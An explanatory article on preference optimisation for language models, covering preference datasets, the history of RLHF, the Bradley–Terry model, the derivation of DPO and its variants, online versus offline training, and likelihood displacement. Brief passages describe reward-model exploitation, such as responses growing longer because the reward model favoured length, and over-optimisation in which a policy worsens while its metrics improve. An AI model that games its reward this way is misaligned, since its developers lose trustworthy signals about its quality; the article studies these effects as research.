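# Preference optimisation: how ranked pairs of responses shape what a language model learns

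## What a preference dataset is and where it is used

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each item in the training data, called a *preference pair*, contains a prompt and two responses to it, with a mark on the response that a judge considered better. Developers usually apply this training once the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions, to change which of many possible answers it tends to give.

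*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical pair from Community Alignment, a public dataset of human choices between responses. A user asks for stylish outfit ideas for a formal event. One response recommends timeless pieces, such as a black tuxedo with a white shirt and a bow tie. The other puts sustainability first and suggests renting or looking in thrift shops. The labeller picked the tuxedo answer, so it is called the *chosen response* and the thrift-shop answer the *rejected response*.

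A single pair teaches a model very little, because the labeller could have had many reasons for the choice. Developers train on thousands of pairs so that the quirks of individual choices average out and the consistent patterns remain. The model should then answer new prompts in the manner of the chosen responses. Controlling which patterns it learns is harder. In the Community Alignment dataset, stressing sustainability lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points, even though 75% of the labellers describe themselves as politically centre or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues think this is probably because sustainability had little to do with what the users wanted. A model trained on such pairs might learn to stay on topic or to avoid the environment as a subject, since the pairs are consistent with both.

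### What the training acts on

For the purposes of this training, a language model is a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt *x*, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), then to the token after that, and so on to the end. The probability of a whole response *y*, made of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, is the product:

π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × π(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

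These products shrink quickly as responses get longer. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Researchers therefore work with the natural logarithm of the probability, called the *log-probability*, which turns the product into a sum. In this example, it is about −69. Raising a response's log-probability by 1 makes the response about 2.7 times as likely.

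*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which usually comes before preference optimisation, trains the model to imitate example responses by raising their log-probability. Somebody has to produce responses worth imitating, and the data contains no examples of what to avoid. A preference pair contrasts a better response with a worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that such relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

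During preference optimisation, researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, where a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, which here are responses. Researchers also keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the *reference model*. In the set-up that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both start as the same SFT model, so they initially give every response the same probability, and any later difference comes from the preference training. The training objective penalises the policy for moving too far from the reference model.

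### Prompts, response pairs and labels

Somebody had to decide what the prompts would be, which responses to set against each other, and who would judge them. Movva and colleagues write these decisions as a product of probabilities. With *x* for the prompt, y_A and y_B for the two responses and ℓ for the label, their factorisation is:

Pr(x, y_A, y_B, ℓ) = Pr(x) × Pr(y_A, y_B | x) × Pr(ℓ | x, y_A, y_B)

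- Pr(x) is the *prompt distribution*, the mix of requests from which the prompts come.
- Pr(y_A, y_B | x) is the distribution of response pairs for a given prompt. It depends on which models or people write the responses. Responses from the policy itself are *on-policy*; those from any other writer are *off-policy*.
- Pr(ℓ | x, y_A, y_B) is the distribution of labels given the prompt and both responses. It depends on the *labeller pool*, which may consist of people or of *AI judges*, language models that score or rank responses.

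This factorisation is just the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any dataset of this shape. It is useful because different people tend to control different factors, and a developer can change one while keeping the others fixed. For instance, sending the same response pairs to a new group of labellers changes only the last factor.

Two definitions follow from the factorisation. *Measurable preferences* are the features on which the paired responses differ at all. *Expressed preferences* are those among them that predict which response the labellers chose. In Community Alignment:

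- Some pairs set a response that stresses sustainability against one that does not, so a preference about sustainability is measurable.
- Labellers mostly picked the response that left it out, so a preference against it is expressed.

A preference can be measurable but barely expressed in the labels. In the same dataset, some pairs contrast a response that makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances with one that gives a definite recommendation, and this difference changed the win rate by only one percentage point. Other preferences can't be measured however many labels are collected, such as a preference between secular and traditional values when the two responses in every pair reflect the same one. Whether a preference is measurable depends only on the prompts and responses, so a developer can check this before paying for any labels.

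The word "expressed" slightly overstates the statistical evidence. Movva and colleagues estimate correlations between features and choices, after allowing for differences in length, so they cannot be sure that a feature caused anyone's choice. This matters less for training than one might expect, because a model can learn a correlation whatever its cause.

### From video clips to chat assistants

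The method took its modern form in work on games and robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the one with the better behaviour, taking three to five seconds on average. A neural network, now called a *reward model*, learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned to behave in ways that the network rated highly. About an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. They found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores.

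Both reasons apply to writing. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to summaries. Developers at the time often trained models to reproduce human reference summaries and graded them with ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlapping wording. Stiennon and colleagues regarded both the training goal and the metric as rough proxies for quality. They collected human comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on them, and then trained the summarising model to score highly on that reward model.

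In 2022 two laboratories applied the recipe to general assistants. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from the language model GPT-3 and hired 40 contractors. Their procedure had three steps:

1. The contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked outputs from the models, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, using 33,000 prompts.
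3. The researchers optimised the fine-tuned model against the reward model by reinforcement learning, using 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

Labellers preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They also preferred the version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Most of these labellers had also supplied the preferences used to train InstructGPT, which would bias the test in its favour, but labellers who had produced no training data preferred it at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense.

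In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two responses at every turn. The team collected one dataset for helpfulness, in which workers chose the better response, and one for harmlessness, in which workers tried to provoke the model and chose the *more* harmful response. Training a harmless assistant therefore requires reversing the choices in the second dataset. The two sets of labels conflicted so strongly that reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, although training on a mixture of both datasets worked.

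Collecting data this way also makes it harder to treat prompts and labels as separate factors, because the response a worker picks at one turn of a conversation affects the prompt at the next. Bai and colleagues observed this effect in their data, where helpfulness conversations drifted towards better responses and harmlessness conversations towards worse ones. Later in 2022, *Constitutional AI*, also from Anthropic, kept human labels for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness. It still describes the human data in the same terms, as a prompt, a pair of model-generated responses and a crowdworker's label.

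All these projects trained a reward model and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov and colleagues removed both steps with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using a formula derived in the next section. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older procedure. Variants soon followed, and *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) lists SimPO, ORPO, IPO and several more.

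### Where the stage sits in a published recipe

The most complete public account of a current pipeline comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that releases its data and intermediate models as well as its finished ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. The institute first trained a base model to predict text, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens. All later training is called *post-training*. The two main variants are OLMo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OLMo 3 Instruct, which replies directly. Post-training for both consists of SFT, then DPO, then *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In RLVR the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known solution, and receives a reward for correct answers.

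| Stage | What one training item holds | Items, OLMo 3 Think | Items, OLMo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A prompt and a response to imitate | 2.3 million | 2.2 million |
| DPO | A prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| RLVR | A prompt and a means of scoring the model's own response | 105,000 | 172,000 |

Post-training is a small part of the whole effort. The 32-billion-parameter Think model took roughly 56 days, about 47 for the base model and about 9 for the three later stages together.

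The order in the table is common among open models, though not universal. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the same order for Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe, and *Represented but misread* (2026) gives the same order for OLMo 2. Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. One branch of the OLMo 3 family, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without preference pairs.

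Much less is public about the preference data for frontier models, the most capable ones of their day. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues reported the size of each dataset and how they had recruited their labellers, and Bai and colleagues publicly released their helpfulness comparisons. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2025 most frontier developers did not disclose their preference pairs, often because of licensing restrictions or intellectual property concerns. Outside researchers work instead with open datasets such as UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and the Tülu 3 mixture, some of which record only which response won, not how much better it was. Findings from open datasets may well carry over to frontier models, but outsiders cannot check this against the developers' own pairs.

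### Is it the common core of alignment training?

One strong claim is that preference optimisation is the common core of post-training alignment, the part of the process that makes a model behave as its developers and users intend. This was close to describing practice in 2022, when Bai and colleagues considered only three steps essential: collecting human feedback, modelling the preferences in it, and reinforcement learning against that model. There are now many more algorithms, but they still use the same form of data. Djuhera and colleagues divide current methods into those that train a reward model and those that don't, and both groups learn from preference data. A finding about what a set of pairs contains is therefore relevant to a whole family of methods.

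The growth of RLVR counts against the claim, because a program that checks an answer needs no preference label. Ettinger and colleagues note that most of the recent efforts to build capable reasoning models had left out preference tuning, with SmolLM3 as an exception. They brought it back for OLMo 3 Think, but earlier work had used it mainly to match human values and preferences, and they used it to improve reasoning. Their pairs contrast strong reasoning with weak reasoning, and are ranked by the size of the model that wrote each response. A DPO stage alone is therefore poor evidence that a recipe relies on it for alignment.

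The boundary with RLVR is also blurred. About a fifth of the prompts in the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 3 Think, and closer to 30% for OLMo 3 Instruct, are general chat. No program can verify the answers to these prompts, so an AI judge scores the responses instead. This is not preference optimisation under a strict definition, because the judge scores a single response rather than comparing two, but it does replace a check of the answer with a judgement of quality.

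Preference data could be common to nearly every pipeline without being core to the result, because it could still account for little of the final behaviour. Measuring how much it contributes means comparing a model before and after each stage, which outsiders can do for families like OLMo that publish the intermediate versions. The comparison is complicated because the effect of the preference stage depends on the model that enters it. While building OLMo 3, Geng and Lambert found that an SFT model that scored worse than its rival could end up far better once both had gone through DPO.

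## How comparisons become a training objective

Training on preference labels requires a *loss*, a number that falls as the model fits the labels better. An optimiser lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters in small steps. Almost every method of preference optimisation bases its loss on the same statistical model of how people choose between two things.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assumes that every response has a hidden score and that labellers usually, but not always, pick the response with the higher one. Researchers call this score the *reward* and write it r(x, y) for response *y* to prompt *x*. The probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is then:

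Pr(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive this formula by assuming that a labeller perceives each response's reward plus some random error, and picks whichever response seems better. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those given by the formula. Labellers therefore often disagree when two responses are close in quality, and rarely when they are far apart. The model also rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually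 beats C and C usually beats A.

A reward model learns these scores from data. According to Rafailov and colleagues, developers often start from the SFT model and add a layer that outputs a single number. With y_w for the chosen response (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser), the loss on one pair is:

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss for each comparison is the negative log-probability of its label under the Bradley–Terry model. Minimising the average loss over the dataset gives the scores that make the observed choices most likely.

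The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so comparisons cannot determine the scores themselves. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no predicted choice. The amount added can differ from prompt to prompt, so if a poem scores 5 and a recipe written for another prompt scores 3, the poem is not necessarily the better answer. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the score of one response removes the ambiguity, and Rafailov and colleagues mention the common practice of shifting the scores so that they average zero. The ambiguity is mostly harmless. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same best policy under the objective described next if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

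### Reward minus a penalty

A policy that simply maximised the learned reward would soon write responses unlike any that the labellers had compared, where the reward model's scores mean little. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the responses that the policy π writes. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model π_ref, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over these responses. This logarithm, the response's *log-ratio*, is 0 if the two models give the response the same probability and positive if the policy makes it more likely. The setting β (beta) determines how much the average reward must rise to offset a given increase in divergence. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy could end up producing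 only a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, reaches it in two steps:

1. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a quantity to minimise, the average of log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β))].
2. The expression under π is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), makes it one. The quantity to minimise is then a divergence between π and this new distribution, plus a constant. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical.

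The best policy is therefore:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The following made-up prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
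| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1, the best policy still produces B more often than C because the reference model gives B three times the probability of C. Halving β gives the reward enough weight to make C more likely than B. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the best policy does too, whatever the reward.

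Nobody can calculate this optimum directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Zeng and colleagues report for Llama 3, there are about 10⁵¹¹ possible responses of 100 tokens.

### Approaching the optimum by sampling

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in most early work of this kind, avoids the sum by trial and error. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his book on the subject, describes a loop that runs for thousands of batches or more:

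1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the training code subtracts β times its log-ratio.
3. A further network, the *value function*, estimates how well the policy could have expected to do.
4. The optimiser makes responses that beat the estimate more likely and the others less likely.

PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. The loop requires four large models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a popular successor, drops the value function. It samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. This also removes any constant that the reward model adds to every score for that prompt.

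### Deriving direct preference optimisation

DPO uses the closed-form optimum in reverse. Instead of starting from a reward and looking for the best policy, Rafailov and colleagues start from a policy and ask which reward would make it the best one. Taking logarithms of the optimum and rearranging gives:

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The last term still contains the impossible sum. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β × log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other removes it:

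Pr(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(β × log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β × log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

Everything on the right-hand side is now a probability that a language model can compute in one pass over the text. The last step is to replace the unknown optimum π* with the policy in training, π, and to fit it to the labels just as one would fit a reward model. Writing *a* for the log-ratio of the chosen response and *b* for that of the rejected one, the loss on a pair is:

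DPO loss = −log σ(β × (a − b))

The term β × log Z(x) cancels because it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the substitution doesn't restrict which preferences can be represented, because for every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, some policy's log-ratios times β express the same preferences. DPO therefore still contains a reward model in a sense, with β times the log-ratio as each response's *implicit reward*.

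The loss takes four lines of code. Since the reference model never changes, Lambert suggests computing its log-probabilities once and storing them, which cuts peak memory by about half.

### A worked example

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. The predicted chance that the chosen response wins is σ(0) = 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, on every pair.

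Suppose that β is 0.1 and that some training has moved the chosen response's log-ratio to +1 and the rejected response's to −3. The policy now gives the chosen response about 2.7 times the probability that the reference model does, and the rejected response about a twentieth. Then:

- The margin is 0.1 × (1 − (−3)) = 0.4.
- The predicted preference is σ(0.4), or about 0.60.
- The loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51.

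The policy has changed a good deal, yet the predicted preference has only gone from 50% to 60%. Predicting the label with 90% confidence requires a margin of about 2.2, which means a gap of 22 between the two log-ratios at β = 0.1, or 4.4 at β = 0.5. The DPO loss has no separate penalty term, so β controls how far the policy must move from the reference model to fit the labels. With a larger β, a smaller movement is enough.

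To reduce the loss, each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to σ(−margin). This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.40 in the example, and close to 0 once the policy clearly favours the chosen response, so pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly count most. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

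Log-ratios of −1 and −5 give the same margin and the same loss as +1 and −3, so training can lower the loss while making the chosen response less likely.

### What the derivation assumes

The algebra is exact, but it shows that DPO and reward-model reinforcement learning share an optimum only under several conditions.

The labels must come from a single reward function through the Bradley–Terry model, which isn't the case when a dataset pools people with opposing tastes. The network must also be able to represent the optimal policy, and the optimiser must find it. In the proof, the policy can assign any probability to any response to any prompt, but a real network has limited parameters, and an update for one prompt also changes its responses to others.

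The most demanding condition concerns the data. A finite set of pairs determines the reward only near the responses it contains, and the DPO loss on a pair depends only on the probabilities of its two responses. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, criticise both DPO and reward-model methods for treating the estimated reward as the true one. If two responses have nearly equal estimated rewards, the one with the much more certain estimate is the safer choice, but neither method takes certainty into account. In theory, DPO can perform much worse than a policy that the data cover well, unless the data cover every policy it might have learned. Barla and colleagues train several policies on separate parts of the dataset and combine them so that a response becomes likely only if all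 of them favour it. This outperformed DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

Rafailov and colleagues intended the reference model to write the responses, but developers often reuse public datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. The normalising term cancels regardless of which model wrote the responses, but the pairs may give poor coverage of the responses that the policy is likely to write.

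### Variants that change one part of the loss

The DPO loss has four separable parts: a function that converts the margin into a penalty, a reference model, a sum over the tokens of each response, and a pair of responses with one label. Most well-known variants change one or two of these.

**IPO** (identity preference optimisation) changes the function. Under DPO, widening the gap between the log-ratios always lowers the loss, so if every label on a pair agrees, the best gap is infinite whatever β is. Lambert presents IPO as a remedy for the resulting overfitting. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

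IPO loss = (a − b − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The pair in the worked example has a gap of 4 and a loss of 1. A gap of 6 would give the same loss, so training reduces the gap when it exceeds 5.

**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) does not need two responses to the same prompt. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that KTO suits data in which people have marked individual responses as good or bad. Its loss raises the probability of each good response and lowers that of each bad one, using a measure of gains and losses from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk. Given paired data, KTO treats the two responses as separate examples. One disadvantage is that it has an extra setting to tune.

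**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) removes the reference model and the separate SFT stage. It adds a preference term to the ordinary imitation loss:

ORPO loss = −log π(y_w | x) − λ × log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l))

ORPO adds a preference term, weighted by λ, to the supervised fine-tuning loss. The term compares the odds of the preferred and rejected responses, where the odds of a response are π / (1 − π). Training on both terms together removes the need for a separate fine-tuning stage, and ORPO saves memory because it doesn't use a reference model.

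**SimPO** (simple preference optimisation) also drops the reference model, and it divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. DPO adds up log-ratios over tokens, so a long response can build up a large total from many small changes. SimPO compares averages instead, and requires the chosen response to win by a margin γ:

SimPO loss = −log σ(β × average log π(y_w) − β × average log π(y_l) − γ)

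Without a reference model, nothing keeps the policy close to its starting point. *Explicit Preference Optimization* warns that training SimPO, which has no reference model, to convergence is never feasible, so developers must stop it early.

**APO** (anchored preference optimisation) addresses an ambiguity in DPO, whose loss fixes only the difference between the two log-ratios and not where each should end up. One version, APO-Zero, scores each response against the reference model separately:

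APO-Zero loss = −σ(β × a) + σ(β × b)

Raising or lowering both log-ratios together leaves the DPO loss unchanged, but generally changes this one.

Among other variants, conservative DPO assumes that a certain share of the preference labels are wrong, and offset DPO requires a larger margin between the two responses when the labeller's preference was stronger.

### Whether the variants make a difference

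Most of these methods first appeared in papers that reported gains over DPO, and each paper used its own models, data and tuning. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) gave eight methods the same two-stage pipeline and searched for good settings for each. On a summarising task with a 3-billion-parameter model, seven of the eight won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and the eighth won 87%.

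Their test of ORPO shows how the effect of a training set-up can be mistaken for the merit of an algorithm. In its original one-stage form, ORPO won 14.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's. When they ran SFT first and then trained with only ORPO's preference term, it won 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. ORPO's main selling point had been that it merged the two stages, but in this test merging them lowered its score.

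Results did depend on whether a method compares the two responses in a pair, as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO do, or pushes each response up or down on its own, as APO-Zero and three similar methods do. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the pairwise methods won 19% to 22% on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, against 14% to 17% for the pointwise ones. The two groups were hard to separate on the 3-billion-parameter models. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down together, which doesn't improve the ranking. If they are right, APO-Zero gives up some ranking ability by specifying whether each response should become more or less likely, which DPO leaves open. So far the explanation rests on small controlled experiments and some patterns in real data.

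Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training each five times on pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. No variant beat DPO by a statistically significant amount, and SimPO did significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points. At 7 billion parameters, however, SimPO came first, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Part of SimPO's deficit on the smaller model may be because Li gave both methods the same β, which multiplies a sum in DPO's loss but an average in SimPO's. Even so, the reversal is hard to reconcile with *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey that describes SimPO as consistently better than DPO and recommends it as the default for most users. SimPO's advantage appears to depend on the model and the task.

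### Reinforcement learning against direct methods

Studies have disagreed on whether DPO outperforms the older procedure. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge model summaries against human-written ones, and DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for PPO's. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues ran both methods on the same five datasets with a 13-billion-parameter model. PPO scored higher on all five, but by an average of only 0.7 points across 11 benchmarks. Its largest leads were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), and it trailed DPO by 2.5 points in truthfulness.

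These experiments changed two things at once. PPO uses a separate reward model, and it also trains on responses that the policy has just written, while ordinary DPO is *offline*, meaning that the pairs stay fixed throughout. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the two. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the model write the responses for every method, including offline DPO. A program marked the mathematics answers and a reward model scored the chat responses, and for DPO these results decided which response counted as chosen. The main difference between the DPO runs was how often the newest version of the policy took over the writing. They trained separate models for mathematics and for chat:

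| Method | Policy that writes the responses | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | The starting model | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | Updated every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Updated every step | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Math500 gives the percentage of correct answers, and the other two columns come from comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Most of the benefit came from fresh responses, and DPO and GRPO did about equally well when both used them. Updating the response-generating model every 10 steps kept much of the gain, and it is more efficient because the responses for all 10 steps can be generated in parallel. Some of the improvement in chat may be spurious, since the reward model gave long answers higher scores and responses grew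 longer during training, although AlpacaEval's scores do correct for length.

Fresh responses help because they show the labeller what the policy currently does. With fixed pairs, a policy can keep getting better at ranking old responses while its own answers get worse. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, accuracy on unseen pairs kept improving as offline DPO continued, but the policy's win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. A developer who uses held-out accuracy to decide when to stop DPO may therefore stop too late. Under GRPO with a reward model, the reward and the win rate rose together over the range tested. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the data needed by any offline method whose responses all come from the starting model, and shows that on-policy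 learning can need far less.

The drawback is that new responses need labels during training. People are usually too slow, so a reward model, an AI judge or an answer checker does the labelling. Online DPO then no longer avoids using a reward model, and its results depend on how well that model judges responses unlike those it learned from. The policy's own implicit reward is a weaker substitute. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), a separate preference model classified newly generated responses more accurately than the implicit reward did.

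The benefit also varies with the task. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, while DPO scored 49.1%. On MATH, a harder set of problems outside the training data, five methods, including these two, scored within 0.54 points of each other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends PPO where the pairs cover too little or where the model must explore beyond them, though it requires four to eight times the training resources.

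Offline DPO remains in use because it takes little compute and is stable. Besides OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, Lambert lists two other model families from 2025 that used DPO or something close to it: NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2, which trained on semi-online data. He thinks DPO produces a solid model, but that laboratories with enough engineers can produce a better one with other methods.

### How much the algorithm matters beside the data

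Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets. Its average score ranged from 51.5 with one set of votes from the Chatbot Arena website to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. The SFT model had scored 56.8, so some datasets made the model worse. Switching from DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback added 1.2 points. By this rough comparison, the choice of dataset changed the score several times as much as the choice of algorithm, although the range includes datasets that few developers would pick for a general assistant. Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the average by only 0.6 points, with most of the benefit in mathematics.

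Later work supports this ordering. Djuhera and colleagues kept DPO fixed and varied only the pairs, and their curated mixture outperformed larger individual datasets. Li estimates that, on one narrow mathematics task, changing the loss function makes a difference of about 1 percentage point and moving from offline to online training makes a difference of about 9. The larger difference is partly an effect of data too, because online training replaces the response pairs during training.

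Benchmark averages can also hide differences in behaviour. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models on UltraFeedback with three algorithms and measured the models' stances on contested topics. On climate change, the average probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, but by only 0.01 with DPO. Bhatia and colleagues regard all these shifts as small, but the pairs were the same each time, so what a model learns depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset.

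## What training does to the probability of each response

Each step of DPO training adjusts the model's parameters, and the probabilities of all its responses move with them. The direction of the step comes from the gradient of the loss. For a single pair, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive gives:

step ∝ β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to raise a response's log-probability fastest.

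- The term ∇ log π(y_w | x) pushes the chosen response up.
- The term −∇ log π(y_l | x) pushes the rejected response down.
- The weight σ(−margin) scales both pushes and is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

Whether a ranking counts as wrong depends on the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response 1,000 times the probability of the chosen one, and training has reduced that ratio to 100. The margin is positive and the weight is below its starting value of 0.5, even though the policy is still 100 times as likely to generate the rejected response.

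Both pushes act on the same parameters, so each of them affects both responses. Write g_w and g_l for the two gradients in the bracket. After a small step on one pair, the changes are approximately proportional to:

- chosen log-probability: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l
- rejected log-probability: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²
- gap between them: ‖g_w − g_l‖²

The last quantity is never negative, so the gap widens as intended, but the first can be. If the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer, the push down outweighs the push up and the chosen response becomes less likely.

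### The loss fixes only the gap

The worked example in the previous section had log-ratios of +1 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. Log-ratios of −2 and −6 give the same loss of 0.51, but the chosen response is then only about one-seventh as likely as it was under the reference model.

Even policies that minimise the DPO loss can differ in how much total probability they give to the responses in the data. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove that if a policy minimises the loss, shrinking the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by a common factor can give another minimiser. The freed probability can go to any responses outside the data, including terrible ones.

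This seems odd for a method whose objective penalises moving away from the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to that penalty. It shows that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers every possible response or only those in the dataset. Under the narrower penalty, the best policy gives each response in the data at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. The proof assumes that some response outside the data has an estimated reward at least as high, which is likely when the data holds only two responses to a prompt. The result shows only that the loss doesn't discourage this policy, not that training will reach it.

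Because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, when the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses must gain it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed that probability shifts towards responses outside the training distribution. Which responses gain depends on how the network represents text.

### Likelihood displacement

By 2024 several groups had noticed that chosen responses often became less likely during DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

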